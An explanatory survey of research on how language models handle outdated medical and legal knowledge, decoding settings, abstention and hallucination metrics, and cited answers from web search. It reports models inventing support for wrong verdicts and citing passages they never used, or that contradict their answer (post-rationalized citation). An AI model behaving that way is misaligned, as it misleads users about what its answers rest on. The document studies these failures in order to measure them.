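Medicine and law are good subjects for dated questions because official bodies publish each new version of a guideline or law with a date. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, compared successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, such as Korean guidelines on treating obesity. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. The options for each question were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

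GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Llama 3.1 8B chose the outdated one 25.3% of the time. GPT-4o chose it only 7.6% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" 36.7% of the time.

Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in training data. The question format may also smooth the decline, because a model can sometimes pick the right recommendation from the options without having seen the guideline, especially if earlier trials supported it. LLMLagBench avoided this problem by asking open questions about unpredictable events, and found sharper drops.

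When the researchers asked what the older guideline had recommended, the models were only 25–54% as accurate as they were on the current one. In *Set the Clock*, by contrast, models usually gave an older answer. Both results fit the idea that models tend to give the version with the most text behind it, whether it's older or newer. Many of the "current" guidelines were already several years old when the models were trained, and doctors may have written far more about them than about the versions they replaced. Guan and colleagues also suggest that training may make models forget older recommendations.

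The researchers also asked models whether they agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases, and its answers followed no coherent pattern in 78.2%. The standard for a correct switch is strict because all 54 answers in a case must be right. A model that answered each question correctly 98% of the time would get all 54 right in only about a third of cases.

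Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, found similar problems with German statutes. They had a language model write 697 questions about amended provisions, and legal experts accepted 312. In one, a tenant objects to a termination notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because a change on 1 January 2025 removed the need for a signed letter.

The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 115 questions about legal amendments after November 2024, without web access. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40.0% of the time and never abstained. Claude reached it 24.3% of the time and abstained 22 times. Guessing would have been right about half the time on the many questions with only two possible outcomes. The researchers chose amendments that changed the outcome, so a model that confidently applies the old law does worse than guessing. Neither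 model gave any answer with fully correct legal reasoning. The researchers may have lowered the scores somewhat by prompting the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, since they provided none in this setting.

Newer models also had trouble with laws that had since changed. In another question, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, though one was available. The order was unlawful then but would have been lawful after an amendment that August. On 113 questions of this kind, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome 49.6% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 37.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 35.4%. They fully applied the correct version of the law in 34.5%, 12.4% and 15.0% of answers, respectively.

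Claude's accuracy rose to about 80% when the researchers supplied provisions from the right period, so most of its errors seem to come from recall rather than legal reasoning. Prior and colleagues found no significant difference between older and more recent cases when models worked from their weights alone. The models therefore recall superseded provisions poorly, but these results don't establish a general bias towards recent law.

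### Training on newer text

The obvious way to update a model is to continue pretraining it on text from after its cutoff. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs about unknown facts is a different method, and it can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. Öncel and colleagues tried continued pretraining on six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using 6 billion tokens of educational web text in the main runs. They tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news.

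Five of the six models improved on events after the original cutoff, where the average score rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on earlier events also rose, by 0.027, probably because new crawls contain many old pages. General abilities hardly changed.

These averages hide many changes in both directions. On true-or-false questions about new events, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model corrected 25.3% of its answers but got another 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right. Across all the runs, a simple formula described the relationship:

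answers lost (%) = 0.60 × answers gained (%) + 2.5

If training corrects 20% of a model's answers, the formula predicts that it will turn another 14.5% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 5.5 percentage points. Some of these changes are probably guesses that came out differently, because a true-or-false question has only two answers.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from learning about the new events. The researchers wrote more questions from pages published after the last of the new training text, so the models could not have read those pages. Five of the six models still improved on these questions, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. They may have learned useful background from the new training text or become better at this type of question. Öncel and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the models had not simply memorised articles, but it also means that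 a higher score on recent events doesn't prove that a model has learned what happened.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, had more control because they invented the updates. They changed a fact about each of 1,000 real people, companies, festivals and other subjects, and had GPT-4o write five news articles about every change. They mixed these articles with real news and continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the collection.

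When a multiple-choice question offered both the old and new facts, Llama still chose the old one 83.6% of the time after ordinary training, and the new one 5.7%. Li and Goyal then had the model write passages about each subject, put these before the new articles during training, and had the model recall related information before answering. With these changes, it chose the new fact 45.1% of the time, about as often as the old one.

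Using a new fact to answer a different question was much harder still. In one invented update, the Edinburgh International Science Festival stopped accepting private sponsors. A model listed the festival when asked which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors. The researchers wrote 60 indirect questions like this, using only subjects on which both models had passed the direct multiple-choice tests. Across three training methods, only 0.3–3.0% of answers reflected the new fact, while 78–85% reflected the old one.

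The reversal curse may explain part of this failure. The question names the sponsor, while the new articles are mainly about the festival, so the model has to recall the festival from the sponsor. The questions were also difficult in themselves, since 25.5% of answers reflected the old fact even when the researchers placed the right passages in the prompt.

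## The same questions under different generation settings

Only a developer can retrain a commercial model, but changing how a finished model runs is easy. The same model can answer at a high or low temperature, briefly or at length, with more or less thinking, and with or without permission to say "I don't know". These settings add no facts to the weights. Several reduce closed-book errors, but none eliminates them.

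### Drawing an answer from the probabilities

Suppose a model gives a person's true birthday a probability of 0.04 and one false date 0.06, and spreads the other 0.90 evenly over the remaining 363 days. Software that uses greedy decoding, which means always taking the most likely answer, will give the same false date every time. Software that samples from the unmodified probabilities will be right 4% of the time.

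Temperature covers the range between these two. If we treat each date as a single token, the software raises each date's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near zero is effectively greedy decoding.

| Temperature | True date | Leading false date | Any other date |
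|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 48% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 67% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model is most often right about this person at a temperature of about 0.4. But the false date is more probable than the correct one at every temperature, because raising two probabilities to the same power never changes their order, so the model can't be right even half the time.

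Greedy decoding is still more accurate on average if the model is calibrated. Suppose the model has the same spread of probabilities for many people, and the date it gives a probability of 0.06 is right for 6% of them. Greedy decoding always picks that date, so it gets 6% of the birthdays right and 94% wrong. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gets only about 0.7% right, because the probability of drawing the true date is 0.06² + 0.04² + 363 × (0.90/363)².

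Experiments on older models found a similar advantage. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had models continue a piece of text and compared the results with Wikipedia. Greedy decoding made fewer factual errors than nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities reach a set total, such as 0.9. But greedy text was also more repetitive. As a compromise, they lowered the total as each sentence went on. For the token in position t, it is

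p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

With p and λ both at 0.9 and a floor ω of 0.3, the total falls from 0.9 at the first token to about 0.35 at the tenth. The reasoning is that a sentence can begin in many ways, but its later words have to agree with the earlier ones.

Temperature matters less when a question offers a few fixed options. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models multiple-choice problems and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1. If a model gives one option nearly all the probability, changing the temperature within this range rarely changes the answer. Temperature has more effect when the model spreads probability over hundreds of possible answers, as it does with an obscure person's birthday.

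A model also assigns a probability to "I don't know", and the way it words its answers can determine whether it gives that reply. Suppose a model asked for a man's birth date would begin an abstention with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise name a month, with a probability of about 0.06 for each. Greedy decoding abstains because no single month is as likely as the abstention. If the same model usually answers in full sentences, it may begin "He was born on" with a probability of 0.7. Greedy decoding then chooses that opening, and a date has to follow.

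### What repeated answers reveal

Asking a model the same question several times separates errors that appear in only some replies from errors that recur. The largest recent test of this kind, from Google, is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts and sampled six replies to each, at the providers' default settings and without search or other tools. The exam does not test rare facts, and many of its tasks are visual, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming.

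The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The main score is the probability that a model gives 16 correct replies, four to each variant. If a model answers a prompt correctly c times out of six, the probability that four of the six replies, picked at random, are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. One wrong reply in six lowers this probability from 1 to 5/15, or one third.

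GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and got all 16 tries right on 92.4% of prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. If each reply had failed independently, the scores for all 16 tries would have been about 70% (0.978¹⁶) and 23% (0.912¹⁶). The real scores are much higher because a model's failures cluster on the same prompts. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed all six times and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

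Giving the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, four attempts instead of one hardly helped: the probability of at least one right reply rose from 97.8% to 97.9%. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it rose from 68.7% to 83.6%, though someone would still have to recognise which reply was right.

This pattern limits the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard can catch an error that changes between answers but not one that the model repeats. The exam counts failures without recording whether the six wrong replies were identical, so we can't tell from it how many the safeguard would miss. Its failure rates are also unusually high for such simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed.

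### Long answers and early mistakes

A long answer gives a model more chances to be wrong. If an answer contains 20 independent claims and each has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

Later claims in an answer depend on earlier ones, because the model computes each token from everything it has already written. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain number is prime. The models usually gave their verdict before their reasons. After a wrong verdict, they often made up support for it, for example by naming a false factor. When asked about these false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

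These errors therefore included many statements the model could identify as false in another context. Changing the temperature did not solve the problem. Asking the models to reason before giving a verdict helped a great deal, though some errors remained. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that are hard to answer in one step, so their experiment shows how an error can spread but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary answers.

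Many current models think before they answer, so they no longer have to commit to an answer in the first word. But the model also builds on the text of its thinking. In the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, final answers were wrong more often when the thinking contained a false fact.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

The simplest way to discourage guessing is to tell the model that it may abstain, but models respond to this very differently. Given the same instruction in LLMLagBench, GPT-4o abstained on almost every question about events after its effective cutoff, while Gemma 3 4B still answered most of them.

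Telling a model to answer only when it is confident can help only if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model might answer 60 questions with 90% confidence and get 54 right, then answer another 40 with 30% confidence and get 12 right. Telling it to answer only when it is more than half sure cuts its wrong answers from 34 to 6, but also removes 12 right ones. The same instruction would not change the answers of a second model that also gets 66 right but is 80% confident about everything.

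### Converting a hallucination rate into wrong answers

To compare models on both knowledge and guessing, we need to know how often each one answers correctly, answers incorrectly and doesn't answer. We can calculate these rates from the figures reported for AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

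Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. The rate is therefore the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer. To convert it:

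wrong answers per 100 questions = hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy)

Gemini 4 Carbon, run with high thinking effort, answered 58% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 42% that it answered wrongly, so it gave between four and five wrong answers per 100 questions. It abstained or was partly right on the other 37 or so.

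The name of this measure is easy to misunderstand. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers and reports an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, correct and wrong answers would add up to an impossible 142% of all answers. Under the correct definition, the model gave about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions.

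That was typical of the period. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at launch, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. That means Grok 4 gave 39 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 gave 49. Only three models had a net score above zero.

The table gives approximate results for four newer models on version 1.1, each at its highest reported effort. The wrong-answer figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is its accuracy minus its net score of 67. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48 and its hallucination rate of 50%.

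| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets more questions right. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Fable correctly answered five of the questions it now abstains on, and made no new mistakes, its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/16 (75%).

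A low rate does not imply much knowledge either, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. On an earlier version of its results page, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%.

The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15% on the original set, compared with 4% on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Scores from different versions should therefore not be compared. Leaked answers are less of a worry because, although Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions, net scores on public and private questions in version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

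### Larger models and longer thinking

Users often choose a model's size in the same menu as other settings, but size is not a generation setting, because a larger model has different weights. Larger models usually know more but don't reliably abstain more often. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, had a hallucination rate below 30%, compared with 48% for the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, which Artificial Analysis attributes to Llama's lower hallucination rate.

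The best-known figures on thinking come from PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

Comparing these three models can't isolate the effect of thinking, because they all think before answering and have different weights. Some readers nonetheless took the rise in hallucination from o1 to o3 as evidence that thinking causes it. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more right ones and more wrong ones. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of them, compared with only 8% for o3.

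A fairer test varies the amount of thinking within one model. On AA-Omniscience version 1.1, Fable 5.2's accuracy was 77% at high effort, 78% at the next level and 79% at the maximum. Its wrong answers stayed at 12 or 13 per 100. The two-point gain in accuracy is uncertain because each model answers each of the 3,000 questions only once, which gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points for an accuracy near 78%. On the earlier results page, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up.

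More thinking may also make a model more likely to attempt an answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. These rates alone don't show whether the extra attempts were worthwhile, because more thinking may also have produced more correct answers.

These comparisons are all between models that already think a good deal. Turning thinking off has a larger effect, as in the experiments on recalling stored facts. *Humanity's First Exam* has similar results for other tasks. With no thinking, Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 replies in a family right only 8.0% of the time, compared with 44.7% at high effort. Low effort produced 78% of that improvement.

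The benefit also depends on the task. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. The prompt for a symbolic task contains everything the model needs, so more steps let it work out the answer. More steps are less useful if the model has misread the picture. Missing facts are probably more like the visual tasks. Thinking can help a model find a fact in its weights or infer it from others, but it can't work out a birthday that is absent from the weights.

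### Incentives to guess

The Gemini 4 results are good evidence that a model can lack many facts without inventing answers. Out of every 100 questions, Argon failed to give a fully correct answer to 52 but gave a wrong answer to only about two. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that missing knowledge makes errors inevitable only if a model has to answer.

On the original question set, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave about 54 right answers and 40 wrong ones per 100 questions, while Argon, also from Google, gave 50 right and 7 or 8 wrong. The two models differ in much more than their willingness to abstain, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But changes in temperature or thinking effort have had far smaller effects on closed-book recall, so a change in post-training is the most likely explanation for the roughly 80% drop in wrong answers.

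Whether scoring caused the change is less clear. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis made much the same argument about scoring as Kalai and colleagues, and it has since added a reward for abstaining to its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. By these weights, Carbon gets about 5.8 + 4.5 = 10.3 points and Fable 5.2 about 7.9 + 2.1 = 10.0, so Carbon is slightly ahead even though it gives 21 fewer right answers per 100 questions.

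Caution therefore helps a model's rank on at least one prominent leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis names lower hallucination as one reason for Argon's high overall rank. We would expect this if developers respond to scoring. But the same index ranks every company's models, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still give wrong answers on half of the questions they don't get right. Google may have had other reasons for making its models cautious, such as customer complaints.

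The new scoring can perversely lower a model's score for learning more facts. If Fable learned the five facts in the earlier example, it would gain 0.5 points on the index for accuracy but lose 0.9 because its hallucination rate would rise. The net score avoids this problem because another right answer always adds a point.

Fable's high hallucination rate doesn't prove that it guesses recklessly, either. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and about 87% of Fable's answers that are either right or wrong are right. The same figures could come from a well-calibrated model trying to maximise its net score or from a model that answers some questions almost at random, because the average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Researchers would need the model's confidence in each answer to distinguish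 the two.

### The cost of abstaining

Caution also prevents some right answers. On the original question set, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, or about 63 right and 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. Compared with Argon, it gave 13 more right answers and about 11 more wrong ones. Their net scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42, because each wrong answer loses one point and the extra right and wrong answers nearly cancel out. A user looking for leads to check might prefer Astra, while someone who will act on an answer unchecked has reason to prefer Argon.

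The choice among the newer models also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of three points, which corresponds to a confidence target of 75%, Fable 5.2 scores about 43 on version 1.1, Carbon about 44 and Argon about 42. With a penalty of nine points, which corresponds to a target of 90%, Fable 5.2 scores about −29, Carbon about 17 and Argon about 29. These figures assume that the models would give the same replies under every penalty. A model that adjusted its replies to a stated penalty could do better.

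It is harder to work out how many right answers a single model loses by abstaining. Argon's accuracy on the original set was 5 points below that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If Argon had learned more facts than the older model, abstaining lowered its accuracy by more than 5 points. To measure the loss directly, we would have to run the same weights on every question twice, first with abstention allowed and then without. Even then, some of the extra right answers in the second run would be lucky guesses.

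Abstaining does less harm when another source can supply the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems that pass difficult questions to outside tools. The model still needs enough knowledge to form the right query. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that interprets MCP as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong subject.

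## Tests of models that search and cite retrieved documents

Even with the right query, a model can give a wrong answer, or give a right one and cite a page that doesn't support it. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions to six AI chatbots with web search. The answer to one question was the date on which Keçiören, a district of Ankara, separated from the neighbouring district of Altındağ. The BBC's Turkish service had mentioned that date on 10 February 2026, when it covered the resignation of Keçiören's mayor.

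### From query to citation

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the two tools that a model with search typically has. One takes a query and returns a list of titles, web addresses and short extracts. The other takes an address and returns the text of the page. The model can use both repeatedly before it answers. The table shows how a model could go wrong at each step in answering the Keçiören question.

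| Step | What the model should do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the query | Search for the history of the district | It searches for the resignation and finds reports that leave out the date |
| Fetching | Open a page that gives the date | The page has a paywall, blocks automated visitors or is missing from the search index |
| Reading | Find the date in the text | It picks another date from the same page |
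| Writing | State what the page says | It adds details from its weights or mixes up two pages |
| Placing the citation | Cite the page that gives the date | It cites a page about the resignation that doesn't |

Small error rates add up. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Assistants sometimes answer without searching. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites a study in which assistants wrote many replies without fetching any page, and at other times fetched many pages but cited few. A model may be most likely to skip a search it needs when it knows a little about the subject. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models were more likely to abstain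 when the item was invented and more likely to give false answers when it was real.

Other systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations can't show where the answer came from, because the model had not seen those documents when it wrote the answer.

### Finding the right page

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots over fourteen days with multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reports in six languages. Four chatbots scored above 90%, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. Over 70% of the errors came from fetching the wrong page or finding nothing relevant. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. When the researchers turned search off for some of the models, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing among the five options would have scored 20%, so the models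 could evidently work out some answers from what was plausible. In a later one-day comparison, removing the options lowered scores by an average of 16–17%.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details from the Hindi report. The BBC is unusually easy to find online, so results for a small local newspaper would probably be worse.

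Retrieval is harder for rare subjects because fewer pages contain the answer. Suppose a search has an independent 50% chance of finding each relevant page. If ten pages state a fact, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.1%, but if only one does, the chance of missing it is 50%. Search still has an advantage over relying on the model's weights, because it needs to find the page only once, whereas a model may need to see a fact many times in training to learn it. Breaking news is also hard to retrieve for the first few hours, because few reports exist, the search index may not include them yet, and older pages about the same people may rank higher.

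Fact-checking also seems to depend on finding the right evidence. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the website PolitiFact had checked. The task was demanding because the models had to match PolitiFact's rating, one of six from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They did poorly even with web search, but better when the researchers supplied selected evidence.

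### Checking whether sources support the answer

Many later tests of citations follow the method of ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). They describe it as the first automatic benchmark for text with citations. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) summarises ALCE's three sets of questions: ambiguous factual questions with several right answers (ASQA), requests for simple explanations (ELI5), and questions whose answer is a list (QAMPARI).

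ALCE scores the answer and its citations separately. For ASQA, for example, the answer score is the share of the correct short answers that appear in the reply, according to *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024). For citations, an 11-billion-weight model judges whether the cited passages imply the statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that are correct. A single score combines them:

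F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reply's citations support eight of its ten statements, but only half of the citations are correct, recall is 0.8, precision is 0.5 and F₁ is about 0.62. Gao and colleagues found that the systems of 2023 had considerable room for improvement. They noted that their test did not include harder questions, such as those that require several steps of reasoning.

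*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a similar test for medical answers with sources from the live web. The researchers asked seven models 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of replies. GPT-4o with web search was among the better performers, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its replies contained at least one unsupported statement.

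An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), explains the method. GPT-4 wrote a question from each of 1,200 pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum. It then split each model's reply into separate statements and compared every statement with every source in the reply. A statement passed if any of those sources supported it, even if the model had cited a different source for it. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs.

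Unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain replies. The replies that a doctor checked for the 2024 version contained between four and five statements on average. If 30% of statements lacked support at random, only about 17% of replies with five statements would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but Wu and colleagues found that about half were. A true statement fails the test if none of the cited pages contains it, so these figures don't mean that 30% of the medical advice was false.

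### What search fixes and what it leaves

Search greatly reduces references to works that don't exist, but it is less reliable at ensuring that a real reference supports the statement it is cited for. HalluHard separates the two problems by testing the same models with and without search. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model adds two follow-up questions to each, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

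An automatic judge then searches for each cited work, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the work exists and supports the claim. It agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of judgments about references and 87.9% of judgments about content. Fan and colleagues call a claim a hallucination if it fails either check, so their rates include true statements with bad citations. In one example, a model gave a correct reference to the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the test includes "time-sensitive knowledge". The test's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

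The table shows the percentage of claims that failed on research questions. The middle column is the overall failure rate minus the reference failure rate.

| Model | Reference missing or wrong | Real reference that doesn't support the claim | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
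| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

For GPT-5.2, nearly all of the improvement came from better references, and almost half of its claims still cited a real work that didn't support them. For Claude, search also halved this kind of failure. Fan and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the models cited different kinds of sources. GPT cited more research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDF files that the models could not open from the search results, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. A model that can read only a paper's title and abstract may fill in the details from its weights.

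Averaged over all four subjects, search lowered the failure rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude. But GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Newer versions have since replaced both models, so these results are a better guide to the kinds of error models make than to how often current models make them.

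Errors can also persist through a conversation, much as an early mistake can spread through a single long answer. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in its later replies.

### Whether the model used the page it cites

A citation can pass all of these checks even if the model never used the page. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its weights, then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The answer and citation look the same either way, so researchers have to change the input and see how the output changes.

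Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-weight model designed to give cited answers. They inserted a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into another passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

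The 55% is hard to interpret, because the model might have cited those passages again without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan checked for this by testing their model with and without planted words in passages that the answer already cited. The model cited 79–90% of these passages again with the planted words and all of them without. The high raw rate therefore came from choosing passages that the answer already cited.

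This objection doesn't apply to passages that the model had not cited before. Planting words in those passages changed the citation for 9–15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the two studies used different models and different ways of choosing and counting the planted phrases.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. Given the same passages, the agents were no less likely to follow the planted words. This suggests that rewarding a model for right answers does little to make its citations honest, although the test could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it can't rule out a small improvement.

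A planted phrase can reveal careless citation, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have read about Heath Ledger in the right passage and then chosen the citation by matching words. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) traced answers by changing the facts in the passages. If a model had answered "1982" and the passages agreed, they replaced 1982 throughout the passages with a false year and asked again. A model that then gives the false year is using the passages, while one that still answers "1982" is using its weights.

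Across six open models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion weights, 1.2–15.7% of answers came from the weights by this measure. The four larger Qwen and Llama models cited a passage for 89–100% of these answers, about as often as for answers taken from the passages. None of these citations could support the answer, because every passage now gave a different year.

Abbas and colleagues tried automatic support checkers, which did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. The researchers argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from its weights cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains the result for ordinary passages, but in this experiment the cited passage contradicted the answer by giving a different year. A good checker should have detected this, so the result also points to a weakness in the checkers.

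The most useful signal compared the probability the model gave to the disputed word with and without the passages. On average, it ranked an answer from the weights above one from the passages 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. This was still too inaccurate to decide which citations to flag. The signal mostly measures whether a fact is already stored in the model's weights, and a model can still take a stored fact from the passages.

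### When a page contradicts the weights

A model should replace an outdated answer when a retrieved page is more current, but not when the page is false, and it has to choose without being told which kind of page it has. Researchers study this choice by asking a question without any document, then repeating it with a document that contradicts the model's answer. In *That's Deprecated!* (2025), the second reply can keep the original answer, adopt the document's, or give a different one.

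*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects early experiments that gave very different results. In a 2021 study, models kept their original answer 47% of the time when researchers replaced a name in a passage. In a 2024 study, models followed a fluent document written to support a false answer 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Swapping a name can leave a passage that makes little sense, because the remaining details still describe the original person.

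The year-swapping experiment also suggests that plausibility matters. The table shows how often two Qwen models kept the original year.

| Change to the year | 7-billion-weight model | 14-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Both models were more likely to reject a year that was far off, but even then they usually copied it. They copied small errors most often, and a reader would find those hardest to spot.

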